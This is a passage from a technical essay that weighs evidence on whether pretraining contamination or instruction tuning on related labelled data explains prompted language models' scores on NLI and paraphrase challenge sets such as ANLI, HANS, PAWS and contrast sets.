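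By contrast, across the three rounds, the search found only 18 (2.5%) of the 719 ANLI test hypotheses long enough for it to check. These 719 are only 22% of all the test hypotheses, but a crawler that picked up a test file would have picked up the short hypotheses along with the long ones. If the OLMo 2 data contained the files in plain text, the search should have found nearly all of the long hypotheses. The few matches might come from papers that quote ANLI items or from hypothesis writers who copied a long phrase from the passage.

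Talman and Chatzikyriakidis warn that their counts would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies, for example in code repositories. But a JSON file leaves most ordinary sentences unchanged, so a 13-gram from the middle of a hypothesis would usually still match, though copies with different spacing or wording might be missed.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-3 are harder to interpret because they do not separate passages from hypotheses, and ANLI is not among the datasets whose overlaps the researchers report inspecting by hand. The most likely explanation for most of the 573 flagged items is that they matched source text, because ANLI had barely come out when GPT-3's web crawl ended and copies had little time to spread. Some of the flagged items may match only text that GPT-3 never trained on, since OpenAI searched all of its filtered Common Crawl documents but trained the model on only 40% of them.

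The GPT-3 figures are also surprisingly low. GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia, the source of every passage in rounds 1 and 2, yet the check flagged only 19% of those items. OpenAI's attempt to remove test material before training could account for this. The filter deleted each matching 13-gram and 200 characters on either side, which would have removed ANLI passages. But the same check flagged 94% of the items in SQuAD 2.0, whose passages also come from Wikipedia. The filter skipped any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten training documents, so it would have left widely copied passages in place, and SQuAD's may be copied more widely than ANLI's. If so, GPT-3 had less exposure to ANLI's source text than its use of Wikipedia suggests.

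The highest figure comes from Meta, where Madaan and colleagues checked the round 3 development set against the training data for two models they had trained. Almost every item shared at least one 8-gram, a run of eight tokens, with that data. This test is much easier to meet than the other two, because a token can be a fragment of a word and a passage of several sentences has dozens of chances to match a common phrase. Madaan and colleagues suspect that the overlap arises because the premises come from public sources. The premises in MNLI do too, and the search flagged large parts of that dataset at low thresholds.

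Sainz and colleagues' database lists ANLI as contaminated for GPT-3 and two Google models, FLAN and GLaM. It counts any share above 0% as contamination, and the entry for GPT-3 evidently rests on the 13-gram overlaps in the table above. That evidence mostly concerns ANLI's reading passages, so the database alone could mislead a reader into concluding that GPT-3 had seen the test itself. BERT and RoBERTa were very probably trained on most of those passages too.

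### HANS

In the one search for HANS, Madaan and colleagues compared all 30,000 test pairs with their training data and found little or no 8-gram overlap. If the same were true of code-davinci-002's data, it would contain verbatim copies of far less than the 28% of HANS needed to match RoBERTa's gap.

The result is less informative for short sentences. HANS premises have about nine tokens, enough for two 8-grams, and hypotheses have about four, too few for any. Some pairs have no 8-gram in either sentence, such as the premise "The judges heard the actors resigned", which has six words, and its hypothesis "The judges heard the actors", which has five. A pair like this could match only across the boundary between the two sentences, and only if the corpus had them in the same order with the same characters in between.

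The other methods are even less suited to HANS. A typical HANS sentence has fewer than 13 words, so it can't contain a 13-gram. Xu and colleagues use 50-character stretches, and "The judges heard the actors resigned" has only 36 characters. Whole-field matching could find a copied pair of any length, but Elazar and colleagues, who used it, did not search for HANS.

Still, many premises are long enough for an 8-gram search to detect. If Meta's training data had contained the HANS test file as ordinary text, thousands of those premises should have matched. The search result is therefore reasonable evidence that the file was not there in that form.

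A search that finds no HANS test sentences is much weaker evidence that the models had no useful exposure to HANS than that they never saw those sentences, because a model could have learned from HANS's training pairs, which come from the same templates. The template behind "The doctor was paid by the actor" could also produce "The judge was thanked by the artist", with the hypothesis "The judge thanked the artist". The two premises share no more than two consecutive words ("by the"), so a search for the first would not find the second. But a model that had seen thousands of such pairs with their labels could have learned that the person named after "was paid by" did the paying, which is what the test item checks.

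The templates pose a similar problem because they have slots for nouns and verbs, so they share almost no 8-grams with the finished sentences. Nobody appears to have searched a training corpus for the templates or the training pairs. Such a search would need to look for sentence structure or features specific to the HANS files, rather than the wording of the test items.

### PAWS

PAWS, where prompting has its largest advantage, also has the most direct measurements of any challenge set's presence in pretraining data. Elazar and colleagues searched for 82 datasets, including PAWS, in two corpora of web text (C4 and OSCAR) and two that add other sources such as books and scientific papers (The Pile and RedPajama). They found both sentences in the same document for 0.05% of PAWS test pairs when searching C4, 0.04% for OSCAR, 0.25% for The Pile and 0.35% for RedPajama.

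The 57% needed to explain code-davinci-002's lead over RoBERTa is about 160 times the highest of these four shares. Even the 15% needed to explain its lead over always answering "no" is more than 40 times the highest share.

Elazar and colleagues write that 67 of the 82 datasets do not appear in the corpora, but they count a dataset as absent if each corpus contains less than 5% of its test items. Many of the 67 have a few matches. In PAWS, for example, a handful of pairs among thousands match. The CONDA database treats such small overlaps as contamination, and lists PAWS as contaminated for C4, The Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama.

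The search and the robustness comparison by Si and colleagues probably used different parts of PAWS. The search used "labeled final", which is the name of the Wikipedia version. The percentages also fit that version, as they correspond to about 4, 3, 20 and 28 of its 8,000 test pairs. Si and colleagues probably used the Quora pairs. Both parts come from the same project and could have reached the web together, so the low figures for the Wikipedia pairs are some evidence about the Quora pairs.

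More generally, four low figures are weak evidence because contamination can vary greatly between corpora. In the same search, RedPajama contained 67.47% of the test items from RTE, the small inference dataset that AdvGLUE draws on, while the other three corpora each contained between 0.13% and 0.20%. For COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, the figure was 100% in RedPajama and 1.2% or less in the other three. We would expect this pattern if contamination usually comes from a whole file that a corpus either includes or lacks.

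Contamination rates can differ even between crawls of the same web. Xu and colleagues searched several Common Crawl releases from early 2025 for SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and classed 2.7% of its test entries as dirty in one release and 33.0% in the next. An average over several corpora is therefore a poor guide to contamination in a corpus that nobody has searched.

### Contrast sets

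None of the searches above included the contrast sets, which are missing from the 82 datasets of Elazar and colleagues, the 24 benchmarks of Xu and colleagues and the lists of contaminated datasets that Sainz and colleagues published. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much of any contrast set is in any pretraining corpus.

Researchers have measured overlap with pretraining data for some of the original datasets. OpenAI flagged 1,955 of BoolQ's 3,270 development items (60%) because they shared a 13-gram with GPT-3's training data. Elazar and colleagues searched for documents containing both the full question and the full passage, and found them for about 3% of BoolQ's test items in OSCAR and almost none in the other three corpora. The comparison is rough because the corpora and items differ, but we would expect this gap if BoolQ's passages are common on the web and its questions rarely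 appear with them.

The results are similar for other datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited. OpenAI's check flagged 94% of DROP, but the matching documents contained only the passages. ROPES asks readers to apply a described cause to a new situation, and Elazar and colleagues found none of its test items in any of the four corpora. For MC-TACO, a dataset about the timing of everyday events, they found 0.14% in RedPajama and none in the other three. IMDB may be an exception, because the CONDA database lists it as contaminated for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its film reviews were already on the web when researchers collected them.

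These figures don't cover the edited versions, and the same methods would give misleading results on those for some datasets. A BoolQ contrast example can keep the original passage and change only the question. An overlap search would flag the example because of the passage, even if nobody had ever posted the new question.

Short edited items are easier to distinguish from their originals. The sentence about Colonel Collins has 14 words, and replacing "once" with "before" changes the seventh. The unchanged runs of six and seven words are too short for the original to match the edited sentence in a 13-gram or even an 8-gram search. A match for an item like this would therefore be strong evidence that the contrast version itself was in the corpus.

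A proper check would involve searching for the edited text alone and then reading the matching documents. This would be a small job for BoolQ, since its contrast set has 339 examples and an index can count a short phrase in under a second.

### What the searches imply for code-davinci-002

The GPT-3 results are the closest available evidence about code-davinci-002, which descends from GPT-3. Any ANLI passages that GPT-3 learned from have probably influenced code-davinci-002 too. But the results don't cover the data that OpenAI added later, which it has not described.

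Copies of a benchmark tend to accumulate on the web as people quote it, repost it and build other datasets from it. Xu and colleagues found 1.4% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in The Pile, whose text ends in 2020, and 32.6% in DCLM-baseline, whose text ends in 2022. DCLM-baseline is also far larger, which accounts for some of the increase. The OLMo 2 data are more recent than anything OpenAI could have collected by June 2021, but they contain only a small share of ANLI's longer hypotheses. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's web text contained the ANLI test sets, though OpenAI may have selected its pages differently.

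Public code is a larger source of uncertainty. A program that collected every text file in the HANS repository on GitHub would get the templates, the training pairs and the test pairs with their labels.

Code collections include data files as well as programs. Elazar and colleagues indexed The Stack, a public collection of source code with more than 500 million documents, and found that its longest document is a JSON file of over 26 million tokens. They did not search the corpus for benchmarks. The CONDA database lists two benchmarks as contaminated for this corpus, the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, but its contributors may not have looked for language inference datasets there.

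Whether the challenge sets were in the training data also depends on how OpenAI selected its code. If it kept only files in certain programming languages, it would have excluded the HANS and ANLI data files, although a script that generates HANS sentences could still have been included. If it kept all text files under some size limit, small sets like the contrast sets would have been more likely to be included than large ones. OpenAI has not said which method it used for code-davinci-002. Searching The Stack for the challenge sets would at least show how often they appear in a collection of public code.

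## Does having seen the text raise scores on challenge sets?

A challenge item in the training data raises a model's score only if the model retained something useful from it. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing finished models' accuracy on items that overlap with the training data and items that don't, and by running experiments that deliberately add test items to the training data. The comparisons include HANS and ANLI, but the experiments described below used other datasets.

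### GPT-3 on overlapping and clean items

To check for overlap, OpenAI divided each ANLI test set into items that share a 13-word run with GPT-3's training data and clean items that don't. If exposure helped, GPT-3 should have been more accurate on the overlapping items.

| ANLI test set | Accuracy on overlapping items | Accuracy on clean items | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
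| Round 1 | 40.5% (200 items) | 35.9% (800) | +4.6 | 3.9 |
| Round 2 | 29.4% (177) | 35.0% (823) | −5.6 | 3.8 |
| Round 3 | 38.3% (196) | 40.5% (1,004) | −2.2 | 3.8 |

The standard error of each difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. None of the differences is distinguishable from zero, and in two of the three rounds GPT-3 scored lower on the overlapping items. Across all three rounds, it scored about 1.1 points lower on them, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −5.4 to 3.2. Since only 18% of the items overlapped, even a benefit of 3.2 points, the upper end of that interval, would have raised the total score by only about 0.6 points.

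This is a weak test, partly because most of the overlaps probably involve only a Wikipedia passage, with no hypothesis or label to memorise. GPT-3 also scored just 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three full test sets, where chance is 33%. Memorised labels could still have raised its accuracy on the overlapping items far above chance. But a model that can hardly do the task is unlikely to answer correctly just because it has seen the passage before, so the test was unlikely to detect any benefit from seeing the passage alone.

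BoolQ is a better test of whether familiar passages help, because GPT-3 could do the task. The model scored 75.8% on the overlapping items and 76.3% on the clean ones, a difference of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.5 points. Exposure to the source text apparently gave it no advantage.

Even a large difference in scores does not necessarily come from memorisation. On PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks, GPT-3 scored 89.9% on items that overlapped with its training data and 79.3% on clean ones. OpenAI found a similar pattern in a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise, and suspected that the items crowdworkers had copied from web pages were easier.

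### Estimated performance gain

The estimated performance gain is a model's accuracy on the whole test set minus its accuracy on the items judged uncontaminated. If a search flags a share c of the items, the gain equals c times the difference in accuracy between flagged and clean items. It estimates the inflation c(s − u) if the search flags the items the model really saw and these are no easier than the rest. For GPT-3 on ANLI, the gains are 0.9, −1.0 and −0.3 points.

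The estimated gain from exposure depends on how much overlap counts as contamination. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared several graded overlap scores, each at a range of thresholds. A poorly chosen threshold can hide a real gain. If it is too low, harmless matches like "a mosaic with chips of" put unexposed items in the contaminated group, and if it is too high, exposed items stay in the clean group and raise its accuracy.

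To choose a threshold, Singh and colleagues computed

z = estimated performance gain / (σ / √N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. They picked the threshold with the highest z, separately for each model and benchmark. A gain based on a handful of clean items gets a low z, because its error term is large. For GPT-3 on round 1 of ANLI, z is only about 0.5.

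Singh and colleagues applied this method to 13 benchmarks and seven models with 1.4 to 65 billion parameters. The benchmarks did not include HANS, ANLI or any contrast sets. For the largest model, Llama 65B, they estimated gains of 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on the programming test HumanEval. They argue that earlier researchers underestimated contamination because they counted only long matches. On PIQA, searching for runs of eight tokens instead of ten raised the share of items with any match from 33.8% to 67.9%, and the estimated gain also rose.

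That criticism also applies to the GPT-3 comparison, which required a match of 13 consecutive words. Some of the "clean" ANLI items may have contained passages from GPT-3's training data, which would have pushed the difference between the groups towards zero.

However, some of the gains that Singh and colleagues report may reflect easier items. PIQA is one of the benchmarks where they estimate a gain of at least 10 points for Llama 65B, and smaller Llama models gained more than larger ones. They suggest that the larger models did so well on the clean items that they had less room to improve. But OpenAI had seen a similar PIQA pattern in a small model and took it as a sign that the overlapping items were easier. The method can't show which explanation is right because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it is correlational.

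### HANS and ANLI in Meta's models

Madaan and colleagues estimated how much having seen the text raises scores on HANS, ANLI, MNLI and SNLI. They used two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that they trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. They found virtually no gain on HANS, MNLI or SNLI. On ANLI, the estimated gain rose sharply at the lowest threshold, but it varied erratically as they raised the threshold and so counted more items as clean. They attributed the rise to the tiny number of clean items and concluded that contamination does not contribute to high scores on these benchmarks.

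For the two challenge sets, the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The search flagged little or nothing in HANS, so the clean part was nearly all of the test set and the gain had to be close to zero. The result would have looked the same if the models had learned from HANS training pairs or from copies the search couldn't detect.

ANLI has the opposite problem, because the search flagged nearly every item at the lowest threshold, leaving few clean ones for comparison. If only 20 items were clean, the standard error of their accuracy would be about 11 points. OpenAI had the same problem with QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation. GPT-3's F1 score was 54.1 on the 38 clean items and 44.3 on the 7,315 overlapping ones, but 38 items are too few to show that exposure lowered the score. Singh and colleagues say their method gives no usable signal when either group is too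 small.

MNLI and SNLI are more informative because the search flagged large parts of both at low thresholds and left enough unflagged examples for a comparison. Even on these sets, only the 70B model's results are very informative. The 8B model never scored above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI during this training run, so there is no sign that it could use either skill or memory on them.

Another weakness is that Madaan and colleagues' overlap score combines all of an item's matching runs. An item can therefore score highly because its phrases appear separately in unrelated documents, even if the model never saw the item itself. On two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, Singh and colleagues found no significant gain using scores of this type, but found a significant gain in three or four of the seven models when they counted only the longest matching run. Madaan and colleagues'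 result is good evidence that public premises alone don't inflate MNLI and SNLI scores much, but it doesn't show how seeing a labelled copy of HANS or ANLI would affect scores.

### Adding test items to the training data

Experimenters can avoid the problem of easier items by controlling the training data. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. One version saw no added test material, a second saw the input text of every test item once, and a third saw the text followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. The table gives each version's average over three training runs with different random seeds.

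| Dataset and measure | Nothing added | Text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film review sentiment (accuracy) | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions (accuracy) | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension (F1) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN and Daily Mail, news summaries (ROUGE-L, overlap with a reference summary) | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |

Exposure to the text with its answers helped more than exposure to the text alone when the model had to write an answer, but it had no clear further benefit when the model chose from a fixed list. On SST-2, the model exposed only to the text did better than the one also exposed to the labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that classification depends mostly on understanding the input, and that the added prompts may have acted as noise.

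SST-2 is the most similar of the four to language inference, since the answer is one of a few fixed labels. But these models were too weak for their SST-2 scores to show much. All three versions scored below the 55.8% they would have got by always answering "positive", and on MMLU all three scored below the 25% expected by chance.

The experiment also shows that comparing clean and overlapping items can miss the effect of contamination. Jiang and colleagues took the model that had seen all the SQuAD answers and divided the items by their n-gram overlap. The model scored 9.9 on the "clean" items and 10.2 on the "dirty" ones, but its overall score was more than two points higher than the uncontaminated model's. Every item had been added to its training data, including the supposedly clean ones, so both groups had benefited. The same could happen with a challenge set if a corpus contained the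 whole file in a form that an n-gram search missed.

### How dose, model size and later training change the effect

Larger experiments found much stronger effects when the training data contained the same items several times. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) added questions from seven benchmarks to the training data with their correct answers. About 6% of the questions came from BoolQ. Some groups of questions appeared 4 times, others up to 144 times, and 10,000 questions never appeared. The researchers removed near-duplicates so that training on one question would not help the model answer another. They measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

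| Model size | Accuracy on questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Each of these models was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the "Chinchilla" scaling laws. A single copy had a much smaller effect, which Bordt and colleagues estimated at up to 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model by extrapolating from the result for four copies. In preliminary runs, they often found differences of one or two points, within the margin of error.

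When all models were trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test text raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 points in the largest. Training on more data reduced the gain. In a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that ratio.

Jiang and colleagues had found that scores rose with repetition up to about 10 copies and then fell, in some cases below the uncontaminated baseline. They note that this did not hold for every dataset and corpus. Bordt and colleagues saw scores rise steadily with up to 144 copies, so the decline is probably not a general rule.

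The advantage shrinks with more training data because models forget. Bordt and colleagues showed this by adding the questions only during an early stage of training and then continuing with fresh text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of data, their smallest model lost the advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the memory remained.

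They also tested OLMo-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, by adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is a standard training setting called weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight decay, the direct contribution of an update made at step t is multiplied by

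(1 − γₜ₊₁λ)(1 − γₜ₊₂λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ)

by the final step T. Bordt and colleagues calculate that, for OLMo-7B, this leaves almost nothing of the updates from the first 40% of training. For the much larger Llama 3 405B, the figure is the first 10%, if its developers used a weight decay of 0.1. In the small models they tested, forgetting was faster than the formula predicts.

Newer experiments suggest that forgetting is less complete than this. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test with the same questions and found that 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. Oddly, the smallest number of copies tested also still had a significant effect, but the numbers in between did not.

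Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that the advantage a model gains from having seen a test set can fade and then return with further training. They continued the pretraining of four models, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. The first 2 billion tokens included five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (programming tasks). The contaminated models scored higher than clean ones at first, but the difference was close to zero by the end. When the researchers then trained the models on ordinary training examples for the same tasks, the difference usually grew to between 2 and 4 points. They did only one training run per condition, so random variation between runs could account for some of these results.

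OpenAI may have trained code-davinci-002 in several stages. If so, its score after a later stage is not a reliable guide to how much it retained from an earlier one.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models, the largest with 344 million parameters, on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Even one copy made the reference solutions noticeably more probable, but models trained on up to 10 copies solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones. Accuracy jumped at around 100 copies.

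### What this implies for code-davinci-002

GPT-3 was trained on few tokens per parameter, which would make contamination relatively hard to forget. It has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, less than a tenth of the Chinchilla ratio. OLMo-7B was trained at more than 17 times the Chinchilla ratio. The experimental model with the ratio closest to GPT-3's is Bordt and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 7 billion tokens, or about 4.4 per parameter. Four copies of the test text raised its accuracy by 20 points.

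If OpenAI added code late in the training of code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3, any challenge sets from GitHub would also have come late, and the model would have had less training afterward in which to forget them.

Whether contamination could explain these results would still depend on the number of copies. It would have to add 9.7 points on HANS to explain why code-davinci-002's gap is smaller than RoBERTa's, 8.9 points on the BoolQ contrast set to explain its lead there, and 34.2 on PAWS. In the largest model in the table above, four copies of a question with its answer added 15.5 points and 12 copies added 30.3. If code-davinci-002 behaved similarly, four labelled copies of the whole set would be more than enough for HANS or BoolQ, but 12 would not be enough for PAWS. A single copy, at about 3 points, would explain none of the results. These comparisons are rough because GPT-3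 is about 100 times larger than any model in that table, and larger models tend to remember more.

### Why challenge sets may behave differently

No published experiment seems to have added HANS, ANLI or a contrast set to pretraining data. None of the studies above did, and Schaeffer and colleagues name none of these sets when they list the benchmarks used in earlier work. The closest is a 2022 study by Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz. Kocyigit and Yildirim report that it used BERT models and included the inference dataset SNLI. Magar and Schwartz distinguished a model's ability to reproduce what it had seen from its ability to use it after fine-tuning. Prompted models are tested on challenge sets without that fine-tuning.

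An inference label may be harder to memorise than a multiple-choice answer, which in most benchmarks is a distinctive piece of text that belongs to one question. HANS uses the same two labels for 30,000 sentence pairs built from a small vocabulary. To recall a label, a model must connect it to one exact pair and not to thousands of others with nearly the same words.

The misleading cues could make recall even harder. A model that relies on word overlap is strongly biased toward "entailment" on the HANS pairs where that answer is wrong. Exposure to the correct label might weaken this bias without reversing it, which would leave accuracy unchanged. But memory could raise accuracy far more for a model that gets almost all of those pairs wrong than for one that already gets half of them right.

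Differences in prompt format also make it harder for a model to benefit from test items it has seen. Jiang and colleagues, like Kocyigit and Yildirim, added test items to the training data in the same format they later used for testing, which makes memorization most likely to help. Someone who prompts a model with HANS is unlikely to reproduce the layout of the dataset file. The Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training data were also in a different format from OpenAI's prompt, and the model scored 90.2% on the overlapping schemas and 86.2% on the clean ones. The standard error of that 4-point difference is itself about 4 points, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

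Other features of HANS could give contamination a larger effect than it had in the experiments. Bordt and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but HANS consists almost entirely of them, so one copy of the file would expose a model to each sentence pattern 1,000 times.

Short answers would also make memorisation more useful. A model that answers "entailment" or "non-entailment" has to reproduce only a word or two, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that models reproduce memorised solutions less reliably as the solutions get longer, particularly when they pick words with some randomness.

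For contrast sets, exposure to the original items may be the larger risk. Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested their models on GSM-Plus, a set of adversarially edited GSM8K problems. After fine-tuning, models that had seen the GSM8K test items did better on those items but barely improved on the edited ones, so contamination made them look less robust. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, they also did somewhat better on the edited problems.

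If code-davinci-002 had memorised the labels of the original IMDB reviews, we would expect it to score much lower on the contrast set than on the originals, because the edits change the correct answer. Its score fell by only half a point. Either it relied very little on memory of the originals, or it had seen the edited reviews too.

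## Have prompted models been trained on labelled examples of the same tasks?

A model that has seen none of a challenge set's test items may still have task exposure, for example from training on ANLI's 162,865 labelled training items. Task exposure, unlike a test set leak, is usually deliberate, because developers add labelled datasets to make a model better at those tasks and at following instructions in general.

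### How labelled examples get into a prompted model

Prompted models are trained on labelled examples mainly through instruction tuning, which means training a model on many tasks written as instructions. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten templates for each of 62 public datasets. For ANLI's melee item, a template might produce the passage, the question "Does this mean that melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat?", a list of possible answers and the correct one, "no". They then trained a 137-billion-parameter Google model on up to 30,000 examples from each dataset and called the result FLAN.

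Instruction tuning adjusts the model's weights on labelled examples, as fine-tuning BERT on MNLI does, but it covers many tasks at once and the model answers in words. People then test the model by prompting it, and call the test "zero-shot" or "few-shot" depending on how many solved examples the prompt contains. A model tested with 16 examples in its prompt, as in Si and colleagues' comparison, could therefore count as few-shot even if it had already been trained on 30,000 examples from the same dataset.

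Testing a base model, one without instruction tuning, used to avoid this problem, but some developers now mix instruction data into the last stage of pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did this with its open OLMo 2 models. After 4 trillion tokens of mostly web text, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on samples of 50 billion more tokens, of which 16.6% came from the FLAN data. That is about 8 billion tokens, or only 0.2% of the total, but no later pretraining followed that could weaken their effect. In *Olmo 3* (2025), FLAN makes up 5.0% of the 100 billion tokens in the equivalent stage.

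Developers can also make training more like a test without adding labelled datasets, for example by choosing pretraining documents that resemble benchmark questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) examines this method.

### Which collections include the training data for these sets?

| Training data | MNLI and ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021) | Included, except in the models used to test inference or paraphrase | Same as for MNLI and ANLI |
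| T0, trained on part of P3 (2021) | Held out | Not ruled out |
| Super-NaturalInstructions (2022), standard training split | Entailment tasks reserved for testing | Not ruled out |
| Flan 2022 | Included | Included |
| OLMo 2, late pretraining | Very probably included | Very probably included |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | Probably included | Probably included |

It is unclear whether any of these collections contains HANS.

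Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task and trained a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test, leaving that cluster out of the training data. They also left out the paraphrase cluster when testing inference, and vice versa, because the two tasks are similar. FLAN's published ANLI results therefore come from a model whose instruction tuning included no inference data.

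T0 is a smaller model trained on P3, a public collection of prompts for existing datasets. Its developers also kept natural language inference tasks out of its training, but that alone would not exclude PAWS, a paraphrase dataset.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 1,600 tasks. According to *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023), the standard English split has 757 tasks for training and 119 for testing, with no type of task in both. The test tasks apparently include inference, since *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions* (2023) uses an SNLI task from the "Textual Entailment" category as a test example.

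Google did not keep these precautions when it merged the collections. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes Flan 2022, which combines FLAN, P3, Super-NaturalInstructions and some further data. The paper lists all three rounds of ANLI as "held-in", meaning that the collection contains them. By the paper's count, Flan 2022 includes 1,556 of the 1,613 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. It leaves out only 57, so at least 62 of the 119 tasks reserved for testing must have become training data. The count is approximate because collections define a task differently. Flan 2022 also contains worked reasoning examples for nine datasets, and *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that one is ESNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations.

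OLMo 2's developers removed from the FLAN data any document that shared at least 10% of its n-grams with a training, validation or test item from their own evaluation suite. The main benchmarks they report include neither an inference dataset nor PAWS, so the filter would not have targeted either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not find most ANLI test hypotheses in OLMo 2's data, but the data could still contain ANLI training items, which have different hypotheses. OLMo 3 uses the same FLAN data with a newer filter, which also targets its evaluation data.

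If code-davinci-002's training data really end in June 2021, they can't include any of the collections in the table. Of the 14 instruction collections in Longpre and colleagues' timeline, only three had appeared by then. However, MNLI, ANLI and PAWS were all public, so OpenAI could have added them itself.

The model's scores give some evidence that it did not learn much from MNLI's training split. It scored 77.6% on MNLI, 11.5 points below RoBERTa, and we would expect a smaller gap if a model of its size had trained on the same labelled examples.

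### Why task exposure changes the comparison

A test is out of distribution for a model when its items come from a different source than the model's training examples. ANLI is out of distribution for RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI, since ANLI's writers were looking for hypotheses that fool such models. It is not out of distribution for a model trained on Flan 2022, because that model has learned from thousands of items that the same process produced. If the Flan-trained model loses less accuracy on ANLI than RoBERTa does, those training items could be the reason, even if no test item leaked and prompting does not improve robustness.

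This is unfair to the baseline only if the baseline hasn't trained on the same data. Flan 2022 also includes BoolQ, but baselines for the BoolQ contrast set have trained on BoolQ too. Likewise, a prompted model trained on MNLI has no advantage over RoBERTa on HANS, because RoBERTa was also trained on MNLI. The PAWS baselines have trained only on QQP, so a model trained on PAWS training pairs would have a large advantage. Zhang and colleagues reported that existing models scored below 40% on PAWS and that adding PAWS training data raised this to 85%, an increase larger than code-davinci-002's 34.2-point lead over RoBERTa.

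McCoy and colleagues similarly found that BERT did very well on HANS when they added HANS-like examples to the MNLI training data. So fine-tuned models can also have small robustness gaps if they are trained on labelled examples like those in the challenge set.

A prompted model that has seen MNLI's training split but nothing like HANS will tend to have a wider gap between its MNLI and HANS scores, just as it would if only MNLI's test items had leaked.

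### How large is the effect?

Longpre and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much this training raises scores on test sets that include ANLI. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an equal mixture of their data sources, then repeated the training, leaving out one source each time. Without the original FLAN data, average accuracy on eight held-in test sets fell from 64.9% to 55.3%. Four of the eight are inference sets (RTE and the three rounds of ANLI). Accuracy on MMLU, an exam benchmark that none of the sources contains, fell only from 47.3% to 45.7%. This suggests that most of the 9.6-point drop came from losing practice on the tested datasets, and relatively little from worse instruction following. The full effect could be larger, because the remaining sources may contain some of the same datasets.

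Li and Flanigan (2023) looked for the effect in *Task Contamination* by comparing the performance of 12 models on datasets released before and after each model's training data were collected. They tested 16 classification datasets, including the inference sets RTE and CB but not ANLI, HANS or PAWS. The models were significantly more likely to beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, on the older datasets. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the training data and the model could not produce examples of the task on request. The model significantly beat the majority baseline in only one of these.

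The newer datasets differ from the older ones in more than age, which weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence that prompted models depend on task exposure. They cover subjects such as legal wills and central bank statements, and only one of the seven is an inference dataset. Li and Flanigan checked that the newer datasets are no harder for fine-tuned models. But a fine-tuned model learns how a dataset uses its labels from training examples, whereas a prompted model has to infer this from the prompt, so specialised labels could make the newer datasets harder for prompted models alone.

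Results from FLAN and T0 also suggest that models can do natural language inference without training on it. FLAN beat GPT-3 on ANLI by a large margin, even though GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 beat GPT-3 on every inference dataset tested, while the same model without the multitask training did not. Neither FLAN's nor T0's instruction tuning included inference data, although the web text used in pretraining may have.

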